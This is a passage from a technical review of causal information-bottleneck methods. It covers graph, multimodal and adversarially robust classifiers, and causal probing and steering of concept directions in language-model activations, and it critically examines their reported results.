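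Because the true motif is known, Du and colleagues also checked the mask directly by measuring what share of the five highest-scoring edges belonged to the motif. GCIB beat three related methods, but the plot's axis is labelled only from 0.2 to 0.5, which suggests that about half or more of those edges lay outside the motif. This result only weakly supports calling the selected subgraph causal.

Du and colleagues also tested GCIB on six drug datasets with different amounts of label noise. Its AUC was 1.0 to 2.2 points above the best competitor's on each. On three of the six, that competitor was a compression method with no causal component. For two of the datasets, they also report results for 25 combinations of the weights λ and β. AUC ranged from 76.6% to 78.8% on one and from 66.4% to 67.7% on the other. They compare GCIB with other methods using the highest score from each grid, and 7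 of the 25 settings on the first dataset fall below the best competitor. Some of GCIB's lead could therefore come from choosing the weights well.

### Pairing, compression or the mask

Du and colleagues removed the three loss terms one at a time. The complete loss did best on all the datasets shown, which suggests that compression and pairing both contribute. They plot these results, but the main text doesn't give numbers for how much each one adds.

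CAL has no compression term, so the effect of recombination is easier to isolate. Sui and colleagues also attached motifs to bases, and varied how often houses appeared on trees. When they added CAL to one common network, accuracy rose from 96.7% to 96.9% on unbiased training data. It rose from 89.6% to 95.3% with 90% of houses on trees, and from 87.5% to 93.2% with 10% on trees. The gain was much larger on biased training data, as one would expect from a method that weakens shortcuts. With a different network, they paired each graph's selected part with its own remainder instead of a randomly chosen one. Accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above that of the network without CAL, so the mask and CAL's other losses account for part of the gain.

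Chen and colleagues found much less benefit in their two-piece graphs. Their comparison includes a network that has a mask but otherwise uses ordinary training. It also includes GREA, which recombines graph parts, and GSAT, which uses a graph information bottleneck. The column headings give the strengths of the two correlations, and the entries are test accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Stable 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Stable 0.8, spurious 0.7 | Stable 0.8, spurious 0.9 | Stable 0.7, spurious 0.9 |
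|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Mask only | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| CAL | 77.0 | 63.0 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| GSAT | 80.5 | 78.1 | 48.6 | 36.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |

When the stable correlation is stronger, GREA and the mask alone both beat the ordinary network by 5 to 7 points, so recombination adds nothing to the mask here. The bottleneck lowers accuracy. When the spurious correlation is stronger, the methods that use recombination or compression perform about as badly as ordinary training.

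Chen and colleagues' GALA is the exception. It trains an assistant network that tends to pick up the strongest correlation, then sorts the training graphs by whether the assistant classifies them correctly. If the assistant relies on the spurious piece, that piece points to the wrong label in the graphs the assistant misclassifies. GALA then looks for a subgraph that graphs with the same label share across both groups. Its advantage is that it uses variation in the data to find the split between causal and spurious pieces, which recombination takes as given.

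### Noise as an instrument

CaMIB adds an instrumental variable, a statistical tool that an earlier bottleneck had already used. Such a variable affects Y only through X and is independent of whatever confounds X and Y. Comparing how X and Y respond to the instrument can reveal the effect of X on Y, even when the confounder is unmeasured.

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, used this idea to defend image classifiers against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer. Their instrument is random noise added to the network's features. The noise is independent of the image's style by construction. For each draw, they divide the change in the network's output by the size of the noise, and they penalise differences between these ratios. Added to a variational bottleneck,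 the penalty had this effect on accuracy for handwritten digits, in per cent:

| Training loss | Normal images | One-step attack | Twenty-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 95.1 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| With compression | 98.4 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| With compression and the instrument | 98.9 | 81.1 | 53.7 |

Compression provides about three quarters of the gain against both attacks. The table has no row for the instrument without compression, so that share might differ if the instrument were added first.

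The noise changes the network's output but not what the picture shows. As in CAL, the intervention is on the network. In the linear model from which Hua and colleagues derive the penalty, the ratio is the same for every draw, whether the classifier uses content or style. The penalty therefore favors a steady response to noise, which is useful against attacks but doesn't identify causes. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a linear causal model cannot describe every case in a deep network.

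### Splitting speech into causes and shortcuts

*Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMIB, which takes the words, sound and video of a person speaking as input. In its main task, Y is a sentiment score from −3 to 3 that annotators assigned to the clip. Interventional relevance can therefore be positive, as with annotators' labels for images, but it could not be if Y were the speaker's actual feeling.

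The method first passes each kind of input through its own variational bottleneck, using ordinary observational relevance. It then merges the results into one vector and multiplies each entry by a learned number c between 0 and 1 to get the supposedly causal part, T. Multiplying each entry by 1 − c instead gives the shortcut part, U. An entry with c = 0.9 appears in both parts, at 90% of its size in T and 10% in U. Rescaling an entry does not remove its information, so T and U can share much of the same information.

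Four losses are meant to make the parts deserve their names. They train the network to

- predict Y from T;
- make the prediction from U uninformative, for instance by giving every class the same probability;
- keep T close to an "instrument" V;
- predict Y from T plus the U of a randomly chosen other clip.

The second loss conflicts with the idea of a shortcut, since shortcuts mislead models by predicting Y in the training data. Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*, make this objection to similar graph methods and give the example of molecular weight, which correlates strongly with toxicity without causing it. If U must not contain anything predictive, and every entry must go to T or U, predictive shortcuts end up in T. Yin and colleagues instead reward the shortcut part for predicting Y.

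CaMIB shows some evidence of this problem. Removing the second loss lowered performance less than any other change, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the shortcut part having little information about the labels to begin with. If so, that part does not contain the shortcuts, since shortcuts are correlated with the labels.

The instrument V is the output of a self-attention layer, which replaces each element of the input with a weighted average of all the elements. The layer's input is the same filtered words, sounds and images that the mask uses, including any shortcuts in them, so V is not guaranteed to be independent of the confounder, as random noise would be. Jiang and colleagues argue that training makes V independent because attention shifts towards features that reduce the loss, but shortcuts also reduce the loss on training data. The third loss pulls T and V towards each other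 regardless of what they contain. Training therefore does not ensure that V is a valid instrument, though V may be a useful summary of the whole clip.

### CaMIB's shifted test

Jiang and colleagues tested CaMIB on CMU-MOSI, a set of about 2,000 video clips, and on a version whose test set was selected so that words and sentiment are related differently than in training. ITHP, the bottleneck model on which they built CaMIB, is the natural comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven levels of sentiment and for positive against negative, leaving out neutral clips:

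| Method | Seven levels, standard | Seven levels, shifted | Two classes, standard | Two classes, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITHP | 46.3 | 43.0 | 88.2 | 81.2 |
| CaMIB | 48.0 | 45.0 | 89.8 | 84.4 |

Under the shift, CaMIB's lead doubles from 1.6 to 3.2 points in the two-class task but grows only from 1.7 to 2.0 in the seven-level task. At least half of the lead is therefore present without the shift and may have little to do with shortcuts. The next best method on the shifted data scored 83.3% with two classes and 44.5% with seven levels. CaMIB has only 2.3% more parameters than ITHP, so size probably doesn't explain its lead.

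CaMIB's gain does not require combining kinds of input either. A text-only version scored 50.4% on the seven-level standard test, compared with 48.0% for the full model and 42.3% for a text-only ITHP.

In ablations on the standard test, removing the instrument loss reduced performance more than nearly any other change. Removing random recombination reduced it more than removing the loss on U. Performance also fell without the bottlenecks on the separate inputs, but it stayed above that of L-MIB, a strong compression method. The mask, instrument and recombination together can therefore outperform compression on this task, but the plots do not quantify the effect of recombination alone.

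Because these ablations use the standard test, they cannot show which component protects against shifted correlations. The closest evidence is a sensitivity test in which Jiang and colleagues varied the weight on recombination in the shifted data. Their main result used 0.9, but seven-level accuracy dropped significantly at 0.8. Such a drop between neighbouring settings looks more like noise from a small dataset than a steady benefit from recombination. Repeating the ablation on the shifted test with several random seeds would distinguish between these explanations.

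## Concept directions in language models

GCIB and CaMIB train a network to build a new representation T, but a trained language model already contains representations. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. The last activation determines the probabilities of the next token. Researchers want to know which part of an activation represents a given concept, such as whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They can measure how strongly a part is associated with the concept, or set that part to a chosen value and see how the model's output changes.

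### Language models on the compression and relevance plane

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, measure association. They estimate both terms of the ordinary bottleneck, I(X;T) and I(Y;T), for whole models. X is the text up to a given token, Y is the text after it, and T is the model's activation at that token. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Scale each activation to length 1 and compare it with 100 random directions. Turn the similarities into 100 weights that add up to one.

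2. Average the weights over all tokens in 10,000 samples of web text. The entropy of the result, divided by log 100, measures how widely the activations spread. Average this over the layers to get H(T).

3. Repeat the calculation for only those tokens that share the same context x. The compression term is I(X;T) = H(T) − Σₓ p(x) H(T|x).

4. Do the same with the text that follows to get I(Y;T).

Most long contexts occur only once, so Conklin and colleagues shorten X and Y to between one and four tokens. Most of their comparisons with performance use one token.

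They applied this to OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers publish snapshots from training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, I(Y;T) first rose, and then I(X;T) fell as the prediction loss levelled off. An earlier theory of deep learning had predicted these two phases. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same path, but the 1-billion-parameter model drifted slowly away from efficient compression late in training. Size alone does not explain the difference, because in the Pythia family, trained on about 7% as much text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding its representations late in training.

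Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models with their average scores on six benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following:

| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| I(Y;T) | 0.08 |
| I(Y;T) / I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The last measure is how well activations distinguish responses that raters preferred from ones they rejected. It also predicted instruction following on its own (0.39), whereas the ratio in the third row did not (0.07).

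They call this ratio "optimality" and conclude that the models approach the bottleneck's bound. But their bound is the line I(Y;T) = I(X;T), which they use because computing the trade-off curve is intractable for large vocabularies. They acknowledge that the line is generally looser than the curve. The gap can be large. In the earlier two-input example, an encoder that receives only X₂ and copies it is optimal in the full-relevance limit, yet its ratio is only 0.53 bits of relevance per bit kept.

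The line is also not a strict bound when the contexts are shortened. It follows from the data processing inequality, which applies only if X is the whole text that T depends on. With a shortened context, T can hold more information about the next token than about the current one alone. The ratio is still useful for comparing models on the same data, but a value near 1 does not show that a model has discarded everything irrelevant. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that a model may retain information irrelevant to its prediction, and that training does not guarantee an optimal bottleneck.

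### Holding information and using it

Even perfect estimates of I(X;T) and I(Y;T) would not show which information a model uses, because neither depends on what later layers do with the activations T. Suppose an engineer adds a coordinate to the activations that copies the current token, and every later layer multiplies that coordinate by zero. The model's output stays the same for every text, but its activations now hold more information about the input.

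Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Position*, using refusal as the example. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activation whether the model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable at that layer. The layer may still play no part in producing the refusal, because an earlier layer could encode something else that influences both. If replacing the activation increases refusals, that is stronger evidence, because it shows that the intervention works on the prompts tested. The model may still have other mechanisms for refusing, and the intervention may not work on new kinds of prompts.

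The classifiers that researchers use to find concept directions also pick up correlated features. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that directions found this way often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that only accompany it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights as a further control. If the analysis finds equally convincing structure there, its result on the trained model is weak evidence about what that model learned.

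### Separating a direction from what accompanies it

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that gives no credit to directions that are only correlated with a concept. Its main example is verbal number. After "the kids", a model should prefer "walk" to "walks". Suppose number corresponds to one direction in activation space. Every activation then splits into T, its component along that direction, and U, everything else. Let Y be the number, singular or plural, of the verb the model produces.

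U can contain information about Y even if the model reads number only from T, so checking that I(Y;U) is zero fails as a test of the direction. Guerner and colleagues show this with a model that produces only two verbs, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. Whether the verb is "go" or "walk" reveals its number, so U contains all H(0.3) = 0.88 bits of information about Y. Reducing I(Y;U) to zero would require erasing the verb's identity as well.

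Both T and U depend on the preceding text, which acts as a confounder. Guerner and colleagues remove the correlation by drawing the two parts independently:

q(t,u) = p(t) p(u).

In effect, they add T from one text to U from another and compute the model's next-word probabilities from the sum. Let I_q be the mutual information in this experiment. In the two-verb example, I_q(Y;U) is zero and I_q(Y;T) is 0.88 bits, as expected if only T determines number.

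This is interventional relevance, up to an additive term, under a protocol that keeps the natural distribution of each part of the activation but makes the parts independent. Unlike the causal bottleneck's protocol, this one depends on how the activation is split. Each candidate direction therefore gets its own experiment, and ranking directions by I_q may give a different order from ranking them by causal information gain.

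Guerner and colleagues define four properties of an ideal split. W stands for the next word itself:

| Property | What should be close to zero | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | I_q(Y;U) | The rest carries nothing about the concept |
| Encapsulation | I_q(Y;T,U) − I_q(Y;T) | The direction carries all of it |
| Containment | I_q(W;T∣Y) | The direction carries nothing else about the next word |
| Stability | I_q(W;T,U∣Y) − I_q(W;U∣Y) | The rest keeps everything else about the next word |

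Containment resembles the compression term because both penalise unneeded information in T. But containment measures only information that affects the next word, and there is no weight β for trading it off against relevance.

Erasure can be perfect even when Y depends on U. If number depended on whether T and some coordinate of U had the same sign, neither T nor U alone would provide any information about Y, and I_q would be zero for both. Only the encapsulation gap would show that information was missing.

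The paper proves that all four properties hold exactly in a causal diagram where a hidden concept variable influences the activation and an experimenter sets that variable. The proof treats Y as the value the experimenter assigned, which is independent of U by design. In the measurements, Y is instead the grammatical number of the word the model produces. The theorem therefore shows that the definitions are coherent, but it is not evidence that a real model ignores U when it chooses between "walk" and "walks".

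### Verbal number and grammatical gender

Guerner and colleagues used LEACE, an existing method for erasing a concept from activations, which finds its direction from observed correlations. They then used the causal scores to evaluate that direction. They did not search for the direction with the best causal scores, because the sums over possible activations are intractable.

They tested number in two English models, GPT-2 large and Llama 2, and grammatical gender in a French GPT-2. For gender, the model had to choose between masculine and feminine forms of an adjective. The first three rows below are shares of the information that the full activation holds about the concept, and the last two are based on its information about other aspects of the next word. Higher is better in every row:

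| Share | Number, GPT-2 large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept information erased from U, observational | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Concept information erased from U, causal | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Concept information in T, causal | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Other information kept out of T, causal | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Other information kept in U, causal | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

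A single direction holds about half the information about grammatical number, and removing it leaves almost all other information about the next word intact. The observational and causal measures of erasure are close for number, so spurious correlation makes little difference. It can matter more for complex concepts. Guerner and colleagues also tested opinions about the food, service, noise and ambiance in restaurant reviews. For one of these, the direction appeared to erase only 27% of the concept by the observational measure but 74% by the causal one.

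For number, T and U together account for only 74% to 78% of the original information. The rest may depend on combinations of the two parts, or the model may be less certain about number when it receives a mixture of two texts.

The steering intervention kept U from the current text, replaced T with values from texts that called for the desired grammatical number, and averaged the predictions. It succeeded if the model then gave the desired verb form a higher probability than the other form. In both English models, the success rate nearly matched the model's ordinary accuracy at choosing the correct form. In the French model, steering did worse than erasing the direction.

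In an earlier version of the paper, Guerner, Svete and colleagues covered only the GPT-2 models and reported results separately for each form. Setting number to plural worked in about 90% of contexts. In French, setting gender to masculine made accuracy lower than it was after erasure, and setting it to feminine made no significant difference. They attribute the French failure to the model, which had fewer parameters and less training data than GPT-2 large. Smaller English models also did worse on number.

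A direction with half the information can give almost full control because the steering test measures only which of two forms is more likely. Steering succeeds whether the desired form is slightly or far more probable than the other, whereas mutual information also depends on the size of the difference. The success rate can therefore be high even if a good deal of number information lies elsewhere in the activation.

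Guerner and colleagues also compared their intervention with real changes to a text. In a benchmark called CEBaB, people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect, for instance by turning praise for the food into a complaint. The change in a sentiment classifier's prediction gives the true effect, which one can compare with the effect estimated by intervening on activations. The next table gives the error in the estimated effect's direction for five-level ratings. Zero is a perfect match, and 1 means no relation:

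| Classifier | LEACE erasure | LEACE with the new intervention | Best method in the original benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

In two of the three classifiers, replacing the concept component predicted the effects of real edits better than deleting it, but replacement failed completely in GPT-2. Better scores inside the activation space do not guarantee that a method correctly describes how a model responds to text.

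These models are old, with GPT-2 dating from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, and Guerner and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2023. Later work supports the general idea that a small subspace can have a large effect. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studies how models infer a task from examples in the prompt. Noise in the learned concept subspace quickly damaged performance, but the model tolerated considerable noise elsewhere. Transplanting only the concept subspace from one prompt to another worked less well than transplanting the full activation, but much better than transplanting the rest of the activation without the subspace. In the middle layers, transplanting the full activation began to work before transplanting the subspace did, so the information may be present before it takes a compact linear form.

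How well steering works also depends on more than whether a direction encodes the concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures how moving an activation changes the total probability of words that express the concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and breaks this effect into three factors. These factors could help explain why steering fails for some directions from which a classifier can read the concept accurately.

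### The true label or the model's output

All these interventions measure effects on what a model does. A causal score gives different answers if Y is instead the true label of the text. Suppose, for illustration, that a model classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Half the reviews praise the food and half mention wine, and the two features agree in 90% of reviews. Human readers judge a review only by what it says about the food, but the model has learned to rely entirely on wine. Its activations contain one direction for each feature. If each intervention sets one feature independently of the other, the relevance in bits is:

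| What someone observes or sets | Y is the reader's label | Y is the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the food direction | 1 | 0.531 |
| Observes the wine direction | 0.531 | 1 |
| Sets the food direction | 0 | 0 |
| Sets the wine direction | 0 | 1 |
| Edits what the text says about food | 1 | 0 |
| Edits whether the text mentions wine | 0 | 1 |

Wine is spurious with respect to the reader's label, since mentioning it in a review does not change what readers think. But mentioning it does change the model's output, so a causal score that takes the output as its target should keep the wine direction. A researcher who discarded the direction as spurious would misdescribe the model.

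When Y is the reader's label, both directions score zero under intervention, because changing the model's activations doesn't change how a reader labels the text. The causal objective would then discard the food direction too, just as it discarded the image when Y was the digit the writer intended. To find out whether a feature is spurious with respect to the label, one has to edit the text and ask readers to label it again, as Deng and Jia do with edited inputs.

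Someone who wants to repair the model needs both the model's output and the readers' labels as targets, because a feature that changes only the output is a shortcut and a candidate for removal. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses shortcuts that models acquire during fine-tuning on a narrower dataset. Its method aims to remove the correlation while leaving the underlying features in place.

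The distinction also affects how to interpret the 22% of number information that remains outside the direction in GPT-2 large. Guerner and colleagues suggest that correlated features may have skewed LEACE's result, or that the model may encode number nonlinearly. Alternatively, the model may actually use the verb's identity, or some other correlate, to determine number. In that case U influences the output, and a correct causal score should reflect that influence.

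When the target is the model's output, researchers can set any activation and record the result, so they don't need to find and measure every confounder, as they would for back-door adjustment. They can also easily create any combination of T and U, even one that is rare in ordinary text.

### Activations that no text produces

The main objection is that some of these combinations never occur when the model reads text. In the two-verb example, these are "go" with plural and "walk" with singular, and drawing T and U independently produces one of them 42% of the time. The model's response to such activations may reveal little about how it normally works.

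Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r,0) and the second from (0,r) gives (r,r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, some points will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also tested three common kinds of intervention on trained models, including adding the average difference between two groups of activations. All three shifted the activations away from their natural distribution.

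The shift is harmless if it moves an activation in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. It is also harmless if those layers depend only on a coordinate's sign and the unusual value has the right sign. Whether a shift matters depends on the claim being made too, because a shift that leaves the final output unchanged may still disturb an intermediate layer that someone wants to explain.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show how shifting activations can mislead researchers. The network has two natural activations for class A and two for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to either B activation makes the network answer A. For one of the B activations, this answer comes from a hidden unit that stays at zero for all four natural activations. An interventional score would indicate that the direction has complete control over the answer, even though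 part of that control runs through a pathway the network never uses naturally.

The altered activation can also behave differently in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context input that pushes the network towards a third class, C. The altered activation switches to C once this input exceeds 0.75, while the natural activations switch only once it exceeds 1.25. A test that used only small values of the context input would miss this difference.

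In practice, interventions can be very large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines vectors that researchers add to activations to make a model perform a task. In two models, these vectors were about 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activation. They had almost no effect when scaled down to the natural size. In one model, a full-sized vector for a different task had a larger effect (0.665) than the vector for the intended task (0.544), so the effect did not depend on using the right direction.

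Small interventions can mislead in the opposite way, by making a direction that the model uses look unused. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) presents evidence that natural activations lie in separate regions, and proposes that later layers pull slightly disturbed activations back into them. A small push along the direction might then have no visible effect. The size of the intervention is therefore part of the protocol, and the same direction can score close to zero under one protocol and highly under another.

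Some researchers check for this problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the altered activations in one model with the natural variation between activations at the same position, and finds that the altered activations' lengths and angles stayed within the usual range. Replacing the activation at one position restored 24.3% of the model's original confidence, while replacing it at the next position restored none, although the two replacements were equally close to natural activations. This is good evidence that general disruption doesn't explain the result. But an activation can have a normal length and angle and still combine features that never occur together.

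### A partial remedy

Grant and colleagues try to keep altered activations close to natural ones. They start from distributed alignment search, which learns the subspace that corresponds to a variable in a simple model of the task. The method swaps the activations in the subspace between two inputs and adjusts the subspace until the network's output changes as the simple model predicts. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the usual score for such methods, which is how often the altered network and the simple model give the same output. Unlike a bottleneck objective, this score has no term for how much information the subspace keeps.

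Grant and colleagues add a training penalty based on the distance and angle between the altered activation and a natural average. For each swap, they compute this average from natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. In a simulation with ten classes, they replaced the usual training on outputs with a version of the penalty alone. The distance between the altered and natural distributions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Subspaces learned this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

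The remedy requires knowing which natural activations have the intended values. It also reduces every kind of shift, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller shift does not rule out hidden pathways. Moving an activation towards an average of natural activations does not always bring it closer to something the model would produce, because the average can itself be unnatural. In their small network, for example, the average of the two class A activations scores exactly zero, while class A requires a positive score.

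*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shifts the distribution of numbers that a model predicts by moving its activations along the curve on which natural activations lie. Moving them in a straight line tended to produce predictions unlike the intended distribution, while following the curve kept predictions closer to it.

Neither approach is easy to combine with causal probing. Guerner and colleagues break the correlation between T and U by creating combinations that do not occur in the text. If the two-verb model were kept within its natural range, only "goes" and "walk" would be available, and no experiment could separate number from verb identity. The same difficulty arose in the addition experiment, where one combination of inputs and confounder never occurred. Better texts can sometimes provide the missing combinations naturally. Sentences that lead a model to output "walks" and "go" would do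 this for the two verbs, and the rewritten reviews in CEBaB do it for opinions about food and service.

### The missing test of the full objective

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the full causal objective, I(X;T) − β I_c(Y|do(T)), on a language model's activations. Guerner and colleagues measure something close to its relevance term but do not optimise it, and they have no equivalent compression term. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) applies a bottleneck to language models, but both terms are observational despite the word "causal" in its subtitle. The paper presents the bottleneck as a conceptual aid, not as a training loss.

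Such a test would need careful design, because the simplest version would not distinguish the causal bottleneck from the observational one. Let the input X be the final activation and Y the number of the next verb, singular or plural. The text influences the output only through this activation, so observing the whole activation and setting it give the same distribution of Y, and the observational and causal classes are identical. In the full-relevance limit, with enough values for T, both bottlenecks would group activations by the probability that the model assigns to a plural verb.

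The two objectives can differ when T is restricted to a single direction or a small subspace, because the rest of the activation then acts as a confounder. They can also differ in earlier layers, where activations at other positions provide other paths from the text to the output. A useful test would restrict T in one of these ways, optimise both objectives on the same activations, and compare the resulting directions on rewritten texts that neither method used.
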